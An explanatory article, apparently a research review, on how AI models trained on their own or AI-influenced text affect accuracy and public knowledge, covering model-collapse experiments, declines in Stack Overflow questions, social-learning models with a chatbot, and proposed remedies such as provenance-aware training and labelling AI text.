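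In this model, a better architecture or more data doesn't raise final accuracy, because people respond to a better AI by finding out less for themselves. If AI models write 30% of the training text directly, the share of people who must find out for themselves rises from about 12% to about 18%. An AI model that repeats whatever most of its sources say, instead of giving each answer in proportion to its frequency, requires a share of 32%, because new facts have to outnumber old ones before it changes its answer.

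The two models differ on what happens when people stop learning. In Le's model, the AI gets worse, which makes learning attractive again and prevents a complete collapse. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the AI stays equally good at context-specific advice however little the community knows, while effort becomes less rewarding.

The population in Le's model recovers only because people can tell which strategy works better. That is plausible for a programmer whose code fails, but someone who takes the wrong vitamin for ten years may never find out. Where users can't see the AI's mistakes, reliance could lower the AI's accuracy below 1 − c. Le derived the model's results and checked them in simulations of the same model, but didn't test them on real users.

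### Different costs, and checking

The result that nobody gains depends on everyone having the same costs. Le also spread costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, with the same average of 0.3, and let models write 30% of the text. The AI's accuracy then settled at 0.81, and the average gain settled at 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI.

People whose cost of finding out is below 0.19 still find out for themselves and are no better off than before. Everyone else asks the AI, and those with the highest costs benefit most. For someone with a cost of 0.6, the gain rises from 0.40 to 0.81. The AI's accuracy now depends on the person who is undecided between asking and finding out, rather than on the average person.

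Checking helps even when the effort required is equal. Suppose people can ask the AI, test its answer against the world with an effort of 0.05, and spend the full 0.3 only when the answer is wrong. Accuracy and average gain then both settle at 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93, with a stable mix of people who check and people who only ask.

However, checking has to be common. By Le's equations, if models write none of the text directly, about two thirds of it must come from people who check. Checking must also take little effort. In this example, once the effort of a check reaches 0.21, checking no longer improves on finding out from scratch, and accuracy returns to 0.70. The model assumes that a check always catches a mistake, so looking up an answer on another page that copied it wouldn't count. A tool that shows where a claim came from could make real checks easier.

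### Two thousand facts that kept changing

Le also tested the copying half of the loop on trained models. The experiment used 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person had a set probability of moving to another city.

The human text always gave current addresses, in sentences such as "X lives in Y". It mentioned the 200 best-known people hundreds of times and the 1,000 most obscure about once each. Every generation of OPT-125m learned from a mixture of this text and text written by the previous generation. In one design, each generation started from the original pretrained model. In the other, it started from the previous generation's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

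After several generations, Le asked the models where each person lived. An answer counted as outdated if it named a city where that person used to live. The table gives averages over generations 6 to 10 for models whose training text was 30% fresh, alongside a comparison model trained only on fresh text.

| People who moved per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Inherited: correct | Inherited: outdated | All fresh text: correct |
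|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

Inheriting weights clearly helped when nobody moved, and the models that did so even beat those trained on entirely fresh text. But they also retained old addresses after people moved. At the fastest rate of moving, the inheriting models gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on fresh text. When just 10% of the text was fresh, the inheriting models gave the correct city for 9% of people and an outdated one for 20%.

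This is the closest laboratory case of successive models carrying forward a belief that was once true. It is milder than lock-in because the inheriting models were still more accurate than the restarted ones at every rate of change, and they kept learning new addresses. It is also extreme for 40% of facts to change between releases, and when 5% changed, only one answer in twenty was outdated. Le used three runs per setting and a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the study had no human participants.

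Ordinary changes in vocabulary and subject matter had little of this effect. When Le replaced all of the text at every generation, the models mostly lacked the new words, and nothing they had copied became false. Outdated copies are a particular danger for facts like addresses, prices and medical guidelines, whose new values contradict the old ones.

### What has happened to Stack Overflow

Most of the field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, list two published estimates of the decline there. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a fall of 25% compared with other websites, and Xue and colleagues found an average fall of 14%. An earlier version of the Xue study found only 2.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on the method.

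The mix of questions has also shifted toward advanced ones. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions averaged 33% of the total before ChatGPT's release and made up about 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, where models had many earlier answers to learn from.

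This is less alarming than a uniform decline, because another basic question about loops in Python adds little to what the site already holds, while a hard question about a new tool may have no answer anywhere. But these figures are shares, so if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72% over the period, the number of advanced questions fell too.

A smaller site shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of AI. Questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a forum for programmers who work with the Ethereum blockchain, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But the cryptocurrency market also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and questions had fallen 64% during an earlier slump, before chatbots could have been the cause.

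The forum's most established users had also largely withdrawn before ChatGPT. Their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022. This counts against Robbins's hope that experienced people will maintain the stock of knowledge, but evidence from Stack Overflow itself gives that hope more support. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which newer users accounted for most of the decline there and experienced contributors stayed active.

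Posting in Reddit's advice forums didn't fall the way it did on Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki compared posts in 26 forums on subjects such as law, money and health with posts in 90 hobby forums, over the first six months after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. They ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%. There were too few AI-written posts to hide even the smallest fall that other researchers had reported for Reddit.

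They also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of forum were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts to forums for casual curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. Han and colleagues did test whether topics on Stack Overflow were already drifting, and found no similar shift between 2019 and 2022. Ibrahim and Zaki's main result covers only December 2022 to May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

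### Wikipedia, and where the effort went

The evidence from Wikipedia is more indirect. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) fitted a model of the site's growth to the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after it, up to August 2025. The parameter linking new pages to active human editors fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the one for AI rose from almost zero to 0.96.

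Nettasinghe and Zhao used page views as a stand-in for demand for AI answers and didn't look for AI-written text, so these numbers don't mean that AI wrote most of the new pages. Any change that made new pages follow readership more closely and editor numbers less closely could produce a similar result.

If people are posting fewer public questions and answers, they may be working through the same problems in private chats or company wikis instead. Kallel and El Louadi stress that existing studies can't distinguish this shift from a real drop in effort. An AI developer may learn from a private chat if the user allows it, but other programmers can't read it, correct it or build on it.

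If the common stock of knowledge is shrinking, Kallel and El Louadi expect AI answers to eventually get worse in the affected fields. This hasn't happened in programming so far. Han and colleagues describe models solving increasingly difficult programming problems over the years in which easy questions were disappearing from Stack Overflow. Part of the reason may be that a computer can run a program to check whether it works, so a model can be trained without a forum. Computers can't check facts such as the water quality of a mountain spring this way, because someone still has to go and test the water.

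## The view that outside information keeps the loop in check

People who hold this view accept that models repeat mistakes, but they argue that real feedback loops are open, meaning that every new batch of text includes material that no model wrote or inspired. They expect this material to gradually dilute the mistakes. If a model wrongly says that a stream is safe to drink from, for example, walkers eventually fall ill and write about it, a council sends a water sample to a laboratory, and people still have guidebooks older than any chatbot.

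A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose every existing page about a spring wrongly says the water is safe. From then on, models write half of all new pages and repeat the mistake as often as it appears in their training text. Walkers who have tried the water write the other half, and 5% of them get it wrong. If each model learns only from the newest pages, the share of new pages that are wrong falls from 100% to about 53% after one round, 29% after two and 8% after five, then levels off at the walkers' error rate of 5%. If models wrote 90% of the pages, the share would fall to the same level more slowly.

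The loop can also spread corrections. A chatbot with access to the laboratory's report can pass it on to thousands of walkers. In some experiments, people gave up false beliefs after talking to an AI.

Researchers have tested part of this argument by training models on the output of earlier models. They began with loops that were almost closed.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125m, the small language model that Le later used too, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial data set as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the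 model on that data set and had it write another one. The published samples run to generation 9.

Given one prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about cathedrals. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, and they lost rare content first. They also began to produce errors that the first model would never have made.

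One paper describes the defects as irreversible, but it also reports that the damage was minor when 10% of the original articles stayed in the training data.

Rare content disappears first because of chance. Suppose that one page in 1,000 mentions a certain spring, and the next model learns from 1,000 pages drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, and a closed loop cannot recover it. As this repeats, claims drop out until only one remains. Shumailov and colleagues point out that each claim's chance of being the last one equals its share at the start. A mistake on 30% of the pages therefore has a 30% chance of becoming the only claim left, even if nobody favours it.

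### Keeping the old pages

Existing web text remains available after a model is trained on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the previous text with each generation's output and adding that output to everything that had come before. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on short children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose from generation to generation when the text was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

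Accumulated data sets are also larger, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replaced data set grow at the same rate but kept it purely synthetic. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so most of the protection came from the original text.

They also proved the result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to the previous model's output. If each generation's data replaces the last, the average squared error after ten generations is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulates instead, the newest batch in generation i makes up 1/i of the pool and adds 1/i² times the first model's error. The total after ten generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100, or about 1.55 times the first model's error, and it never passes 1.65 times that error, however many generations follow.

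Even when data accumulated, image models trained on photographs of faces kept the main differences between people but stopped producing details such as glasses. According to *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), earlier work also found a slow decline when each generation learns from a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. This matters because developers can't train on unlimited text.

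Old pages also preserve old mistakes. In the spring example, suppose every round adds as many pages as there were at the start, and developers keep every page. After five rounds, 48% of the pool is still wrong, compared with 8% when each model learns only from new pages. Keeping old pages, the usual remedy for model collapse, therefore slows the correction of a mistake that was common when the loop began.

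These experiments provide little evidence about whether models' output is true. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories used as "real" data, and the later models stayed close to those stories regardless of what they contained.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Part of the dispute was over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

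Schaeffer helped write the 2024 reply, so the review doesn't come from a neutral party, but it concedes a good deal to the other side. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that models trained on accumulating web data won't become catastrophically worse but will lose some rare content, though they can't say how much or how fast.

Their estimate of the timescale applies to total collapse, where only one output remains. In the simplest model, the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the amount of data and its variety, so developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But rare information, such as the only page about an obscure spring, can vanish in the first round.

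Their most useful point about false beliefs concerns a proof by Shumailov and colleagues about bell-shaped data. In a closed loop, the spread of the data shrinks to nothing while the distance from the truth grows without limit. The distance grows because the average drifts in small random steps and nothing corrects it, not because the spread is lost. This drift resembles a false belief more closely than lost variety does.

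### One real data point

A small amount of outside data can prevent collapse, but it may not stop the models from drifting. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss. Each model in their loop learns from many data points generated by the previous model, plus a few from outside. They found that a single outside point per round can prevent collapse, however many generated points there are.

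A coin example shows how this is possible. The model estimates the chance of heads, generates a million tosses from its estimate, and fits a new estimate to them. The generated tosses shift the estimate at random, with no bias in either direction, and the shifts get smaller as the number of tosses grows. Adding one real toss pulls the estimate very slightly towards the truth on average. With ten million generated tosses instead of one million, both this pull and the variance of the random shifts fall to a tenth of their size, so the balance between them stays the same.

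However, the estimate never settles. For a fair coin and one real toss per round, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the long-run estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. The model still produces both heads and tails most of the time, so it hasn't collapsed, but its estimate gives almost no information about the coin. With 100 real tosses per round, the estimate is within about 3.5 percentage points of the truth two thirds of the time. Even after 1,000 rounds have supplied 100,000 real tosses, the estimate is only as accurate as a plain average of 201, because each round discards the earlier tosses.

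King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point could be enough to prevent collapse in all cases. In the preprint, however, the effect of outside data depends on the model and on where the data come from. Jangjoo and colleagues also note that large neural networks work in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

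### How much fresh text is enough

If developers keep the old data and fresh data keep arriving, the models can go further and approach the truth. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, call this arrangement contaminated recursive training. Every round adds real samples and samples from the latest model to one growing pool, and the next model learns from the whole pool without knowing which are which. After t rounds, the error is at most proportional to

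t^(−min(p, α))

Here α is the share of real data in each new batch, and p is how fast the same kind of model improves when trained on clean data. A common value for p is 1/2, which means that four times as much data halves the error.

With p at 1/2 and constants left out, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 rounds if more than half of each batch is real, 10,000 if a quarter is real, and ten billion if a tenth is real. These figures are upper limits, so the true numbers could be lower, but *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) finds the same turning point in the actual speed of learning the average of bell-shaped data. Learning is about as fast as it could be while models produce less than half of each batch, but above half it slows without limit as the synthetic share grows.

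Turgeman and Tirer also give an exact condition for the models to reach the truth. It depends on the share of the whole pool that each round's new real data makes up, added up over all rounds. If this sum grows without limit, the models reach the truth; otherwise, they keep a lasting error. With equal batches, the batch from round t makes up about 1/t of the pool when it is added. If 10% of every batch is real, the sum is therefore about 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If the real share of each batch halves every round, the sum stays finite.

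The same test reproduces the lock-in threshold of Qiu and colleagues. In their one-person loop with a gain of 0.9, the person's own readings supply about a tenth of the total certainty every round, so the sum of these shares grows without limit. With a gain of 1.1, that share eventually shrinks by about 9% a round, and the sum stays finite. The two groups of researchers agree on the mathematics but make different assumptions about how fast repeated material builds up compared with fresh evidence.

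Wang and colleagues tested their theory on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they trained on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no real text, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero. With 10% real text per round, the output stayed mostly as varied, and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen articles. This is consistent with the formula's enormous round counts, because a model can improve steadily and still be far from the truth.

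The theory leaves out several features of real training, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in training language models. It assumes that model output goes straight into the next data set, whereas people choose, edit and share that output first. It also treats every text as either real or synthetic, which doesn't fit a trip report that a walker wrote with a chatbot's help.

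The theory also assumes that models reproduce what they have learned in its true proportions. But developers often set a model to a low temperature, which makes it choose likely words even more often than they appear in its training text. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) finds that low temperature leads to collapse, even if a limited amount of outside data arrives every round. This is consistent with Le's finding that rare words vanish much faster when models learn only from the most likely text.

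### A faithful copy of a mistake

These results hold even if the real data are wrong. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fresh data keep coming from the same biased source, the models converge on the bias as fast as they would otherwise have converged on the truth. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid rather than on a bacterium. A model trained on the medical literature of 1975 would have had entirely human data and shown no sign of collapse, but it would still have advised ulcer patients to reduce their stress.

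The models recover only if the source of fresh data improves. If the bias in that data fades, the models' bias fades too, but no faster. In medicine, the source improved because researchers looked for the bacterium and found it, and no mixture of existing texts would have replaced that work.

A model's answers can also affect the fresh data, which is the harder problem. In the spring example, the walkers judged the water for themselves. Suppose instead that when a chatbot has told walkers the spring is safe, half of those who would have blamed the water blame their lunch. The share of wrong pages then levels off at about 10% instead of 5%. If nine in ten blame their lunch, it levels off at about 34%. Even with such strong influence, only a minority of pages contain the mistake, which supports the case for outside information up to a point.

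But these figures hold only if the chatbot repeats each claim as often as its sources do. If it always gave the majority's claim instead, the mistake would stay on just over half of the new pages, even if no walker listened to the chatbot. Models write half of the pages and would repeat the mistake on all of them, and the walkers' own 5% error rate would keep it in the majority.

A healthy model is also weak evidence of a healthy public debate. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes the closed technical loop of model collapse from an open social loop, in which people and institutions select what to keep from a model's output. The social loop can affect a community without retraining the model. Thousands of walkers could trust the same wrong answer while the model keeps its full range of words and facts. Conversely, a model could lose its rare content while people continue to learn about springs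 from one another.

People can also form a nearly closed loop without computers. Foffano reports in *Lost in Retraining* that Marsili thinks the mathematics could help describe word of mouth and how culture passes between generations, where people also learn largely from what earlier learners produced.

### Answers that don't depend on opinion

Models can learn some things without relying on what people believe. In programming, a model writes several versions of a program, a computer runs each one on test cases, and training makes the successful versions more likely. A method that crashes fails the tests even if every forum recommends it. OpenAI describes synthetic coding practice for GPT-6 Astra. Where that practice comes with working tests, an earlier model can supply the exercise while the tests determine which answers are right.

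Mathematicians can use a proof checker such as Lean. A person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A mistaken argument fails at the faulty step, however popular it is. The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to read the statement.

Experiments provide a similar check on claims about the physical world. Researchers can test a model's suggestion that a certain filter removes the parasite by running water through the filter and counting the parasites left. The count doesn't depend on how many web pages praise the filter. Experiments do take longer than running a program, though, and instruments can be faulty, as the thermometers in the lock-in example were.

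Even a good check can introduce errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a verifier that discards some of a model's output before the next round of training. The verifier reduces random error but may push the remaining output towards its own bias. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the unfiltered output has a variance of 9 and no bias, a verifier that cuts the variance to 1 and adds a bias of 2 lowers the average squared error from 9 to 5. If it adds a bias of 3 instead, the error rises to 10.

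A set of program tests that leaves out empty lists is biased, but a programmer can fix that by adding a test. Bias is harder to fix when the verifier is another language model or a panel of users, because they may share the mistake they are supposed to catch.

### Questions with and without a cheap check

How far outside information protects people therefore depends on what they are asking.

| Question | Outside check | What it takes |
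|---|---|---|
| Does this program sort a list correctly? | Running it on test lists | Seconds on any computer |
| Does this theorem follow from its assumptions? | A proof checker | A proof in a formal language |
| Is the spring safe today? | A laboratory test | A visit, a sample and a fee |
| Does a daily vitamin prevent heart disease? | A long trial | Years, and thousands of volunteers |
| Should Ruth Bader Ginsburg have retired earlier? | None that settles it | Agreement about values as well as facts |

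Developers can repeat the checks on programs and proofs millions of times during training without waiting for new publications, so mistakes in these areas are unlikely to last.

The claims about the spring and the vitamin can be checked, but only if someone wants the answer enough to go to the trouble of checking. If good advice leaves fewer people willing to do that, the share of fresh information shrinks, and the convergence results give less and less assurance that the loop will stay in check.

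Training on checkable problems might still help with other questions. A model that reasons better could advise the user to boil the water because forty pages all describe the same hiker, or because sheep are grazing upstream. That would be useful, and nobody would have to visit the spring. But reasoning can't supply a measurement that nobody has made, just as Le's models couldn't have used it to work out where someone had moved.

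On questions of value, people can check the relevant facts, such as a judge's medical history or the makeup of the Senate, but they can't measure how much weight each fact deserves. New evidence about the weights comes from other people's judgements, and those people may have asked the same chatbot.

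## The view that the design of the system decides the outcome

On this view, a developer's design choices determine whether the feedback loop helps people pool what they know or distorts that knowledge. The choices are whose text a model learns from, how much of its earlier output carries over when it is updated, and whether one system serves everybody. Acemoglu and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a working paper released without peer review.

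### Two people without a chatbot

The paper builds on a standard model of social learning named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Everyone takes only one measurement, at the start. In every round, each person replaces their belief with a weighted average of their own belief and other people's.

Suppose Anna and Ben want to know how many degrees the mountain spring has warmed since last year. Anna measures 1 and Ben measures 0. Their thermometers are equally good, so the best estimate is 0.5. Anna weights her own belief at 0.9 and Ben's at 0.1. Ben weights his own belief at 0.7 and Anna's at 0.3.

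After one round, Anna believes 0.9 and Ben believes 0.3. After many rounds, they both believe 0.75. Ben listens to Anna three times as much as she listens to him, so her measurement ends up counting three times as much as his.

The learning gap is the distance between this final shared belief and the plain average of the original measurements, here 0.25. It measures how badly people pooled their information, not how wrong they are. If both thermometers read two degrees too high, Anna and Ben could have a gap of zero and still be wrong.

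### Adding a chatbot

The chatbot in the model takes no measurements. It learns from people's beliefs by the rule

a(t+1) = ρ × a(t) + (1 − ρ) × m(t)

Here a is the chatbot's answer and m is the weighted average of people's current beliefs, with training weights that the developer at least partly controls. ρ (rho) is the share of the old answer kept in each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. The chatbot's first answer is the weighted average of the original measurements.

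Each person then gives the chatbot a weight of β (beta), which measures their reliance on it, and gives the remaining 1 − β to the usual average of their own and other people's beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone still reaches a shared belief and derive a formula for it. If Anna and Ben both have a reliance of 0.2, the formula gives these learning gaps.

| Training weight on Anna | No chatbot | Fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | Slow updating (ρ = 0.8) | Very slow updating (ρ = 0.99) |
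|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

With equal training weights, the chatbot helps because it passes more of Ben's measurement to Anna, who would otherwise mostly ignore him. Slow updating helps further. When the chatbot learns mainly from Anna, it widens the gap, and slow updating widens it further.

This happens because slow updating preserves the chatbot's first answer. When everyone relies on the chatbot equally, that answer makes up a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the final belief. In this example, the share is 18% with fast updating, 50% with slow updating and 95% with very slow updating. The first answer is free of feedback because it comes from measurements that nobody has yet discussed, but it still depends on whose measurements the developer chose to count.

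### How fast is too fast

The paper's main theorem concerns a developer who doesn't know exactly how people talk to one another or how much they rely on AI. The population has a majority and a minority group. Members of the same group are h times as likely to be in contact as members of different groups, so a high h means a segregated society. The developer has to pick one training weight for the majority that reduces the learning gap at every level of segregation in some range, however much each group relies on AI.

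Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a range of training weights meets this standard when ρ is above a certain threshold, and that no such range exists when ρ is below it. The theorem assumes that h is always more than twice the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's, and that the highest possible value of h is more than 20 times that ratio. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

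The proof shows that the threshold is at least 0.5, and it can be much higher. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and h could be anything from 5 to 41, the paper's formulas give a threshold of about 0.98, so the AI has to keep about 98% of its old answer in every round. At a ρ of 0.99, the acceptable training weights for the majority run from about 0.58 to 0.69.

The standard is so hard to meet mainly because people rely on the chatbot unequally. Suppose Anna ignores the chatbot and Ben gives it a weight of 0.5, with equal training weights. Ben used to give Anna's belief a weight of 0.3. He now gives her 0.15 directly and another 0.25 through the chatbot, while she still gives him only 0.1. The gap is 0.19 with slow updating and just over 0.25 with fast updating, which is slightly worse than without a chatbot. A developer could compensate by giving Ben more training weight,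 but that would overcorrect if Anna were the one relying on the chatbot.

If both groups relied on the AI equally, the difficulty would disappear. Under the paper's formula, the final belief would then lie between what people would reach without AI and what the training weights alone would give. A developer who weighted each group by its size would narrow the gap at any updating speed. A developer who knew the degree of segregation and each group's reliance could also find helpful weights at any speed, as Acemoglu and colleagues show in an appendix. The problem identified by the theorem therefore comes from combining fast updating with ignorance about users, not from fast updating alone.

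The model doesn't fix the length of a round, so it is hard to say which real systems fall below the threshold. If a round is a day of conversation, an AI model that developers replace twice a year keeps more than 99% of its old views per round. But a chatbot that searches the web can reverse an answer overnight, even if what it learned during training changes slowly.

### Whose text counts

The paper also calculates how much overrepresentation does harm when groups rely on AI equally. If the majority is twice the minority's size and has more than 80% of the training weight, the AI always widens the learning gap. This effect grows as society becomes more segregated. In general, the threshold for the majority's share of the training weight is π²/(π² + 1), where π is the majority's size divided by the minority's.

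Giving the minority extra weight in training doesn't reliably correct the distortion. When the minority has more than half of the training weight and reliance on AI is low, the AI narrows the gap only at intermediate levels of segregation. In a well-mixed society there is little distortion to correct, so the extra weight overcorrects. In a very segregated one, the groups talk too little to bring the AI's overweighted answer back towards the average.

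### One global system or several local ones

To compare architectures, Acemoglu and colleagues add a second topic. Suppose people in the mountains know about springs and people on the coast know about tides. Each group starts with measurements on its own topic and a belief of zero on the other. A local AI system for springs learns only from people in the mountains, and one for tides only from people on the coast. Everyone can use both systems, but each group relies more on the system for its own topic than the other group does.

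Under these conditions, the local systems narrow the gap on both topics at any updating speed. In one case worked from the paper's formulas, twice as many people live in the mountains as on the coast, and contact is five times as likely within a group as between groups. People give the system for their own topic a weight of 0.5 and the other system 0.2, and ρ is 0.5. The gap ranges from 0, where everyone learns what the informed group measured, to 1, where nobody does. The local systems reduce it from 0.24 to 0.08 for springs and from 0.76 to 0.28 for tides.

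Replacing the local systems with one global system makes at least one topic worse. The global system must use the same training weights for both topics, so the mountain group has the same influence on beliefs about tides as on beliefs about springs. If that influence is 70%, the gap is 0.3 for springs and 0.7 for tides. The two gaps always add up to 1, but under local systems they always add up to less.

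This result depends heavily on the ban on topic-specific weights. Without it, a single language model could learn to weight mountain pages more heavily on springs and coastal pages more heavily on tides, and would then behave like the paper's local systems. The result also depends on the assumption that uninformed people start at zero. In the model, a coastal resident who knows nothing about springs pulls the average down as if they had measured zero, but a real one might say "I don't know" or not write about springs at all. The theorem is a good argument for weighting sources by their knowledge of each topic, but a weaker one for building separate systems.

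This is consistent with the knowledge-collapse model of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which more pooling always raises welfare. People in that model pool what they found out through their own effort, while the global AI here pools beliefs that it has already influenced.

### If people keep measuring

Anna and Ben's mistake lasts because neither takes a second measurement, so no new information can correct it. The gap existed before they had a chatbot.

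In *Non-Bayesian social learning*, Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012) study people who average one another's beliefs in much the same way but receive new private observations in every round. Each person updates on their own observation by the usual rules of probability, then averages the result with what their neighbours believed in the previous round. Everyone eventually learns the truth if information can travel between any two people, directly or through others, and the group's combined observations are enough to distinguish between the possible answers.

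This holds even if the most persuasive person learns nothing from their own observations. The chatbot in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is like that person, because it influences everyone and measures nothing. If Anna and Ben kept measuring, the chatbot could slow their learning, but it could not stop them from reaching the truth at any updating speed. If they stopped measuring, Jadbabaie and colleagues' equations would reduce to DeGroot's, and the early distortion would remain.

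Continued measurement wasn't enough in the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues, because people there add up certainty instead of averaging beliefs.

| Model | New measurements | How people combine reports | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | None after the start | Averaging | A shared belief with a lasting gap |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | Every round | Averaging | The truth |
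| Qiu and colleagues | Every round | Adding up certainty | The truth or lock-in, depending on the loop gain |

A developer can influence all three results, but design matters more when people stop measuring, because it then affects what they finally believe. When people average and keep measuring, design affects only how long a mistake lasts. That can still matter for a fact such as whether the spring is contaminated, which may change again before people correct the mistake.

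Real users don't follow one fixed rule, either. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) notes that most models of this kind keep the rule for combining beliefs constant over time, and often give everyone the same rule. Both assumptions fail when people change how much they trust a chatbot.

### Training models to count observations

Training models to use provenance has the most direct experimental support of the proposed remedies. Huang and colleagues gave two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, questions that each included a starting probability, the past accuracy of four sources, and the reports and their provenance.

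In one of the paper's prompts, the question is whether a valve is open, and the starting probability is 65%. A source named Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Under the paper's formula, her report raises the probability to 85%. Then Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it without checking the valve. The correct answer is still 85%, but treating Cleo's report as a second, equally reliable check would raise it to 94%.

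Both models learned from 4,000 families of related prompts. Each model had three training runs with each method. Ordinary training taught the models the correct probability for some prompts in each family, and the new method added three penalties.

- The model should give the same answer when the only additions are copies or irrelevant reports.
- It should respond to a new observation by the correct amount, however many copies came before it.
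- The order of the reports should make no difference.

After ordinary training, two copies caused about three quarters as much drift in Qwen3-4B as eight copies did. The new method removed most of this drift. In tests that combined new observations with copies or other new observations, it also reduced the typical error in how the models responded to the new observations, from 0.68 to 0.40 units of log-odds in Qwen3-4B and from 0.75 to 0.41 in Phi-4-mini.

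A model could achieve low drift by ignoring every later report. Huang and colleagues ruled this out with pairs of reports that had the same author and result, one a copy and the other a new measurement. The retrained models still responded to new measurements about as accurately as before.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar numbers. When the starting probabilities and accuracy records lay outside the training range, the error in how the models responded to new observations fell by only 11% in one model and 14% in the other, and the models' probabilities became slightly less accurate. The new method also used 13 prompts from each family instead of 7, so part of the gain may come from the extra examples.

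Getting correct provenance is still the larger obstacle. If a record wrongly lists a copy as a new measurement, a model that relies on it will count the same evidence twice, and the opposite error will make the model discard evidence. Huang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or false records, larger models or human users. They point to earlier methods that infer copying from how closely sources agree and when they are updated. These methods might recover some of the missing links between web pages.

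### Labelling AI text

Labels that mark text as AI-written would let developers leave it out or give it less weight. The gain could be large if the labels are accurate. Suppose a quarter of new text is fresh data and models wrote the rest. If developers used labels to remove two thirds of the AI text, half of the remaining text would be fresh. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, that can be enough for errors to shrink at the same rate as with clean data.

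The remedy's weakest point is this calculation's assumption that everything without an AI label is new evidence. If a walker learns from a chatbot that the spring is safe and then writes so in their own words, the text is human-written but contains no new observation. Conversely, an AI-written summary may be the only public account of a laboratory test. Double counting depends on where a claim came from, which a label recording who wrote the page doesn't show. The paired reports of Huang and colleagues separate authorship from origin, since both had the same author but only one contained new evidence.

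Labels would be more useful if they also recorded the source of each claim. A page could state that a chatbot drafted it from one named water test, and a developer could then count that test once, no matter how many pages mentioned it. Writers and websites would have to keep records that few keep now. People who want to spread a false claim also have a reason to fake these records.

### Keeping text from before chatbots

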